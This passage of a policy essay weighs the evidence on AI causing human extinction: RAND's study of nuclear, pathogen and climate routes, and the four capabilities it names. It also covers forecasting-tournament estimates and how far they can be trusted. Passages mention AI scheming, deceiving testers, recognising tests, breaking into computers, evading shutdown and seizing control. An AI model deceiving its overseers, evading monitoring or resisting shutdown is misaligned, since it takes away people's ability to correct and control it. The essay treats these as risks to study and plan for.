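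Before a scenario like this could enter the national register, somebody would have to turn the part about loss of control into a specific emergency, estimate its likelihood and impact, and find a department to own it. That department would also need to persuade the steering group that the emergency differed enough from existing entries. Under the official method, new research can be grounds for adding a risk, so a finding from horizon scanning is eligible. But the Government Office for Science leaves out probabilities, so the department would have to supply one or at least show why the event passed the threshold.

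Actual events have often prompted officials to add a risk to the register. Hilton noted that they added volcanic ash only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was highly probable. They added disinformation in 2020, after false claims had led to attacks on mobile phone masts, and cyber attacks on water infrastructure this year, after reports of attacks on the sector.

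Severe space weather is a more encouraging case. Anderson (2025), in *Solar Events*, told Parliament that the government added it to the register in 2012 because of lessons from the 2010 volcanic eruptions. Solar storms are unrelated to volcanoes, so officials had used one surprise as a reason to look for others. They could likewise use the summer's incidents with AI agents as a reason to look for more serious failures that the current entries leave out.

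The return to a five-year horizon makes this easier. Take-Off describes AI systems that surpass experts from 2029 onwards, which a five-year assessment made in July 2026 would cover but a two-year one would not. However, if officials classed loss of control as a malicious threat, the two-year limit would apply, and they could leave Take-Off out without deciding how likely it was.

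## RAND's test of the claim that AI cannot cause human extinction

The British government's scenarios for 2030 include AI systems that resist human control, but they don't address whether such systems could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined that question in May 2025 at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. They doubted that AI could cause human extinction, and tried to disprove their own view in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

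Vermeer, who led the project, explained its design in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", so one convincing scenario would prove them wrong. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

RAND's researchers counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They then examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

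The researchers were sceptics with every reason to look for flaws in a scenario, so one that survived would deserve attention. But sceptics may stop searching too early, so their failure to find a route to extinction is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

### Three routes, three verdicts

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, Vermeer argues, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Ash would darken and cool the planet, causing a nuclear winter, but there would be less ash than after the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

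The comparison with the dinosaurs is only partly reassuring, because a smaller disaster might still be enough to cause human extinction. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), an assessment published in *The Lancet* in October 2026 named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though with a low likelihood.

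RAND's researchers also judged that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because command systems have strict safeguards. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports their warning that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. This judgement needs regular checking because a government could undermine it with one procurement decision, whereas the argument about the number of warheads should hold for longer.

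The researchers could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he thinks engineered pathogens could probably come closer to 100% lethality. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that isolated themselves, which an AI system would have to find and destroy.

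If the disease reached everywhere equally, the 800,000 survivors would be thinly spread, with about 100 in a city of a million people and one in a town of 10,000. Many of them would be alone, without doctors, electricity or a reliable source of food. A remote island that closed its harbour in time would be much better off, because it would keep its families, farms and skills. The case for survival therefore depends more on isolated communities than on the small fraction of people who would survive infection.

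Climate change produced the most surprising result. If AI merely sped up ordinary warming, Vermeer expects that people would survive by moving, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called deliberately changing the climate to do harm "malicious geoengineering". The Sociable quotes them as describing it as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, so they had not shown that AI made it much easier.

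The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis weaker than the claim that AI cannot cause human extinction. A scenario that the researchers cannot rule out does not refute the hypothesis, so it could survive even if AI had a substantial chance of killing everyone. Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

### Four capabilities to watch for

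The team concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

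The last requirement is needed because AI depends on power stations and data centres, which would stop as their workers died, before the system had found all the survivors. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI system lacking any of the four would fail. He also thought that someone could plausibly build one that had all four, perhaps without meaning to.

If all four conditions are necessary, extinction cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. For example, if a planner thinks there is a 2% chance that AI systems will be able to run without human maintenance by 2035, the planner should put the chance that AI causes extinction by then at no more than 2%, whatever they believe about the other three conditions.

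Multiplying the four probabilities together would be a mistake, because the capabilities may not be independent. A system clever enough to run a chemical plant might well be clever enough to deceive its operators. If each capability had a 10% chance of appearing, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, but 10% if they always appeared together.

The list also gives planners something to monitor. Nobody can measure how close humanity is to extinction by AI, but people can look for progress towards each capability. A monitoring programme might use signs like these:

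| Capability | Possible signs | How easy they are to see |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | Models pursue harmful goals that nobody gave them | Hard, because some models recognise tests |
| Control of physical systems | Governments connect AI to weapons; companies let it run hazardous plants | Easier, if operators have to report it |
| Persuasion and concealment | Models manipulate people in experiments or hide their actions from testers | Mixed, because successful deception leaves little trace |
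| Survival without people | Robots repair data centres, power stations and the factories that supply them | Fairly easy, because the changes are large and physical |

Some of these signs have already appeared. Vermeer writes that developers are building more autonomous systems and have seen that AI can scheme and deceive. The OpenAI incidents of summer 2026 came later, and *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) cites a similar report from Anthropic, whose systems broke into computers at three organisations. These incidents are relevant to concealment and, to a lesser extent, to control of physical systems. They are not evidence that any model has the goal of exterminating people or could keep operating without them.

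AI could not cause extinction if it lacked any one of these capabilities, so a planner with little money could start by monitoring the one that is easiest to observe. That seems to be the ability to survive without people, because an industrial economy that ran itself would be difficult to hide, and today's AI depends on a great many workers.

Even so, planners might get little warning. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. People would have bought the robots for ordinary reasons, and their behaviour would not look alarming before the update. Planners would therefore need to track how many capable robots exist, what they currently do, and who can change their software. They would also have to decide what to do when a warning sign appears, which is the purpose of a tripwire.

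The bigger doubt is whether all four capabilities are necessary, because the team derived them from three scenarios and other scenarios might not need them all. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paper clips turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Although it does not set out to kill anyone, people die because it uses up what they need to live. ABC News reports that some researchers fear that misalignment of this general kind could cause extinction without any malicious intent. A monitoring programme that looked only for an intent to kill would miss this risk.

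An AI system also might not need to be able to survive without people to cause their extinction. In another passage quoted by The Sociable, the RAND researchers warn that a much smaller human population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. An AI system might therefore cause a collapse and stop working when the electricity failed, but leave so few people that a later drought or epidemic killed the rest. People could also supply some of what an AI system lacked. In the pathogen scenario, the researchers still expected humans to oversee and carry out the attack, so a shortage of capable robots offers limited protection if an AI system has human helpers.

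### What a failed search can show

Finding one workable route to extinction would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three does not rule out other routes. The failure is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers were likely to find a workable route if one existed.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists, and that the researchers would find an existing route 60% of the time. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that a route exists:

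(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The search reduced the probability from 50% to 29%, which is a useful reduction but still leaves it far from zero. If the researchers had only a 10% chance of finding an existing route, the probability would fall only to about 47%, and the search would provide very little evidence.

Another limitation is that RAND tested each method separately. The RAND team acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several. Each method would then have less to accomplish, so nuclear weapons could still be part of a larger plan even though RAND found that they could not kill everyone by themselves.

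The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, argued that the search had little chance of success from the start. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it objected that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods humans already know about. On this view, the researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, so the 10% figure in the example above is too high.

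A reader of the critique replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory had not offered a specific new method. It conceded that its scenario was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it, and called this an "inherently frustrating property" of the subject.

This is a serious problem for the critics, because if an adversary can always think of something that analysts cannot, analysts have no chance of finding its plan. A failed search then leaves the probability at 50%, however thorough it is, so no investigation could count against the scenario. The planner again faces the problem posed by Pascal's mugger, who can answer every doubt by claiming greater powers.

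But the reply doesn't show that AI can't cause extinction either. Analysts can fail to think of a method that exists, and their difficulty in describing one is ambiguous evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, admitted in September 2026 that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. A sceptic can take that as a sign that no scenario is workable, while someone more worried can answer that a chess beginner would lose to a grandmaster without being able to describe how the grandmaster would win.

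The beginner in the chess comparison cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can be certain that a grandmaster left with only a king will not deliver checkmate. Similarly, looking for things that any extinction plan would require is more promising than trying to list the plans. RAND tried to do this with its four capabilities, and critics could test that list by describing a route to extinction that needs only three of them.

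### Disasters that fall short of extinction

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not count as extinction under RAND's test, although it would kill more than 8 billion. For a government that wants to protect people now alive, the expected loss is almost the same as for extinction. The difference matters much more to someone who also counts future generations, since extinction would prevent them from existing. RAND's verdict on nuclear weapons is therefore no reason for a government to stop worrying about AI and nuclear war. The Observatory notes that the RAND team itself saw serious risks that AI could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons or gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

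The Observatory's strongest objection is that an AI system could take control without killing many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by the Observatory's count killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that was its goal, without having to reach every isolated community during one chaotic epidemic.

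The example probably makes taking control look too easy. Germany had already invaded with an army that could occupy the country, while an AI system would need robots or human collaborators to do the same. But RAND's test was not designed to detect the scenario in the objection, and that scenario could be permanent even if nobody died afterwards.

Other RAND researchers have studied these wider dangers. Nearly three months after the extinction study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which called for emergency planning for loss of control. Their definition of loss of control requires only "potentially catastrophic" consequences, so it covers many events that the extinction study left out.

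Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, later worked with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux to model how AI could gradually erode human agency, people's capacity to set and pursue their own aims. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes a future in which AI has shaped all the options that people choose between. He warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when they lose control, and that the change could feel like a convenience. This could happen without AI having a hostile objective or control over weapons, so monitoring the four capabilities might give no warning of it.

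### Advice without probabilities

Vermeer's team did not estimate how likely extinction was. He says forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause it by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such predictions were useful for making policy or reducing risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The range does little to help a finance ministry, because with a world population of more than 8 billion, it implies anywhere from zero to over 800 million expected deaths.

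Most of Vermeer's recommendations make sense anywhere in that range. He advises governments to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also protect people from disasters that don't involve AI. He also supports AI safety research because it should reduce smaller but more certain harms.

He also argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". This advice is harder to justify without an estimate of how likely extinction is. Few people would give up new medicines to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but many would to avoid a 10% chance. The study found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, which suggests a lower probability but doesn't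 show that it is low enough to justify continuing development.

Vermeer recommends fewer warheads and better disease surveillance, which would make each route to extinction harder for anyone to use. The Observatory's accusation that RAND recommends a "wait and see" approach is therefore not quite fair. Apart from safety research, though, nothing on Vermeer's list would slow the arrival of an AI system with all four capabilities.

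## The forecasting tournament of 2022 and how far its low probabilities can be trusted

RAND's researchers declined to estimate the probability of extinction by AI, but a planner who wants to calculate an expected loss or apply a threshold needs one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, made the most systematic attempt to provide it with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources.

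### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The others were experts, mostly on one of the risks in question. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, about its four stages:

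1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and the organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. The explanations and arguments ran to more than five million words.

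The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and scored well if they came close. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions that could be checked. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the real outcomes. It is unknown whether that holds for events eighty years away.

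### An eightfold disagreement

For the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median answers of the superforecasters and of the AI experts, about 30 of whom answered these questions:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
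|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Four months of argument did little to close the gap. According to Karger, the medians for extinction by 2100 had started at 0.5% and 6%, and he thought the news at the time might explain some of the movement. A follow-up study with 22 participants looked for evidence that would change their minds. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, where there was a long record to consult, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything.

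The participants may not have been typical of experts or superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. Karger recalled three superforecasters who refused to join because they thought the experts were wrong and the subject wasn't worth their time. He warned against assuming that the true figure lies between the two groups' medians.

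Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, a measure called reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts were in that group. This would support the low estimates if reciprocal scoring identifies good long-range forecasters. But the superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

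### What had happened by 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which checked the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that already had answers. It found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

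| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI has since moved on from school competitions to solving open problems in research mathematics.

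The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters but did worse on climate technology, so the AI results alone don't show that they understand technology better or that their 3% deserves more trust. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

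Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast did better than individuals, but no better than extending the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well on such questions until one of the events happens, so its success is a poor reason to dismiss rare threats.

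The institute had hoped that forecasters' short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and the long-range estimates. Karger had expected this, because the short-range questions were about things like test scores and computing costs, while extinction also depends on how governments respond and how much power people give to AI.

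Faster AI progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, by their own account. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they gave a median of 1%. The experts' median on the same assumption was 6%, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives.

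### What a surprise at 2.3% proves

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 2.3% chance happen about 2.3% of the time, or once in every 43 forecasts. If they make forty unrelated forecasts of this kind, the chance that at least one of the events happens is about 60%. So the mathematics result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

A long record could show whether a forecaster's low probabilities can be trusted. Suppose a forecaster gave a 2.3% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and eight of them happened. A well-calibrated forecaster would see eight or more only about 0.2% of the time, so bad luck would be a poor explanation.

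The four AI results count as more than one surprise but fewer than four, because the same general improvement in AI lay behind them all. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening if the results were unrelated, but the chance could be as high as 2.3% if they always came together. The Olympiad result was nearly four times as likely on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters', which is moderate evidence that the experts had the better view of AI progress.

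No such record can settle whether the probability of extinction is closer to 0.38% or 3%. If there were 100 comparable, independent threats, the chance that none of them happened would be about 5% if each had a 3% probability, and 68% if each had a 0.38% probability. A hundred cases would therefore be quite informative, but humanity has only one, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if extinction occurred.

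Ordinary accuracy scores do not help much with small probabilities either. The Brier score, a common one, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost zero. The scores are nearly the same even though the forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000. A forecaster could overstate every rare danger this much and still score very well. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) discusses the same problem in statistical models, which can be well calibrated overall but unreliable about extreme events.

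Researchers can get around the shortage of evidence by asking forecasters about simulated worlds, which can be run repeatedly to measure how often an event happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models this way. Every model overestimated the probability of its rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% when the true average was 1.5%. More capable models overestimated less. People may not make the same mistake, but the size of the models' error also depended on how the question was asked, which certainly affects people's forecasts too.

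### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public. When asked for a percentage, the public gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100, which was between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The organisers then showed the same people a list of known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million.

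The second answer is 600,000 times lower than the first. With a world population of 8 billion, the public's expected number of deaths fell from 160 million to about 270, although nobody had given them any new information about AI. Their estimate for extinction from all causes also fell, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The list may have pulled people's estimates down too far, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the more considered one. When the organisers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and picked whatever figure seemed to mean that. Asking for percentages can push estimates up instead, because 1% can look like the smallest answer above zero. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist when an interviewer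 asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, and put it at about 15%.

Comparisons can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. During the podcast, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison can be shown to have helped because the death rate from stings is known, but there is no known rate for checking estimates of extinction by AI.

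In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute described a "Heisenberg effect" in forecasting, where people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked about them. If that is right, a survey about extinction partly creates the concern it measures. Even two surveys that ask for percentages can disagree. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

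A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, thought the superforecasters and experts were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even if the effect were a thousand times weaker for the experts, it would still change their estimate by a factor of 600. By the time of Karger's 2024 interview, the organisers had not yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts.

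The format of a probability also affects how readers understand it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a higher one than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Using the same denominator avoids this, so the two tournament medians would become 38 in 10,000 and 300 in 10,000.

### Higher estimates

Later expert estimates have tended to be higher, though they often concern different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as they were. The highest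 figure in the published list of the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

The threshold for these catastrophes is far lower than the tournament's. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would losses of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. The tournament required more than 10% of humanity to die, or roughly 800 million people. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the tournament reported medians. If nine people say 1% and the tenth person says 60%, the median is 1% but the average is 6.9%.

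All 24 risks came out above 5%, which is a little suspicious. If they were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, there would be a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, even with safeguards. The risks overlap, so the true implication is weaker, but probably few of the experts would have given so high a figure if asked directly. The format may be partly responsible. The experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, and someone who wants to put a little in the top level can easily put 5% there. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and the 10% line as a reference point, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across that line.

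In September 2026, the public heard much higher estimates for extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team at Anthropic, supported the warning Jacob Coxon issued when he resigned, and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported this alongside estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios observed that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, but that nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

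Other published estimates range even more widely. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120 and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over about the same period, which is 20,000 times as high. Ord also counted disasters that ruin humanity's future without killing everyone.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk into steps and gave each a probability. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. These multiply to about 14%, and further steps lead from there to a permanent catastrophe. His overall estimate by 2070 was above 10%. He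 asked readers to hold it "very lightly", and acknowledged that dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the result, while using fewer can hide how many things have to go wrong.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which in their view looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a percentage. They also argued that forecasters' records on ordinary questions can't establish their skill at predicting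 very rare events, and that a government needs better grounds than this before it restricts what people may do.

The tournament's organisers accept much of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm their views where they ran little risk of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

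The main reply is that decisions rely on probabilities even when no one states them. A minister who spends nothing on a threat has judged it too unlikely or too small to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which appeared before the essay, compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the choices, rough expert judgement is all there is to work with.

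In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that rounding 888,328 forecasts about world politics to coarser categories, like those analysts use when they write "likely" or "unlikely", made the forecasts less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer a percentage to "significant risk" on questions where forecasters get regular feedback, but it does not show that anyone can tell 0.38% from 3% for an event that has never happened.

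Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single figure here is reliable enough to justify a costly policy. Their argument is weaker against Karger's recommendation, which is to try several figures and see whether the decision changes. He mentioned a study by the economist Matt Clancy of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers. The results changed a great deal depending on whether Clancy used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. Karger thinks people should be less confident about the answer when this happens.

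### One threshold, opposite verdicts

The UK's classified risk assessment has used a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose a planner had applied it to extinction by AI in late 2022, using the tournament's medians for 2030 and spreading the risk evenly over the eight years:

| Whose estimate | Chance by 2030 | Chance per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000,000 | Leave it out |
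| AI experts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 40,000 | Keep it |

The superforecasters' estimate is 80 times too low to meet the threshold, while the experts' is two and a half times the threshold. The planner followed the rule exactly in both cases, so the choice of whom to ask determined the decision.

The period also matters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which passes the same test. The public's answer of 1 in 30 million fails it over either period, while their answer of 2% passes easily. Saeri and colleagues wrote in their summary of the tournament that its forecasters had estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction by AI. That is the experts' figure, and the summary leaves out the superforecasters' figure, which was eight times lower.

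The choice of forecast matters less when the action is cheap. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and a government values each life saved at £2 million. With 8 billion people at risk, the measure is worth about £6 trillion on the superforecasters' figure and £48 trillion on the experts'. A worldwide restriction on AI that cost £20 trillion would be worth its cost only on the experts' figure, but a £1 billion research programme with the same effect would be worth its cost on either.

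The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on these risks, the experts still put AI first, but by the end of the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of it.

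## The search for evidence that would change sceptics' minds, and the value of information

At the end of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction still differed by a factor of eight. A planner who cannot tell which group is right could identify what evidence would bring their estimates closer together and watch for it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify such evidence in April and May 2023.

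In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe their project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence should change each side's mind. They asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered fairly soon, here usually by 2030, and whose answers would change someone's estimate of a larger risk.

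### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were mostly AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

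For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise their opponent's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion accounted for only part of these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the then-recent release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

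In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The sceptics thought killing everyone is hard and many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Timing explains more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.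 Many of the sceptics were therefore placing the danger in a later century more than dismissing it.

### How the study scored a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and what the overall risk would be if it was.

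The researchers worked out the estimate for a "no" themselves, using the fact that a consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

In the study's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% comes to 20%.

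A crux scores well if it is likely to move the estimate a long way. The score, which the study calls the value of information, is:

score = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new estimate *q* and an old estimate *p*:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

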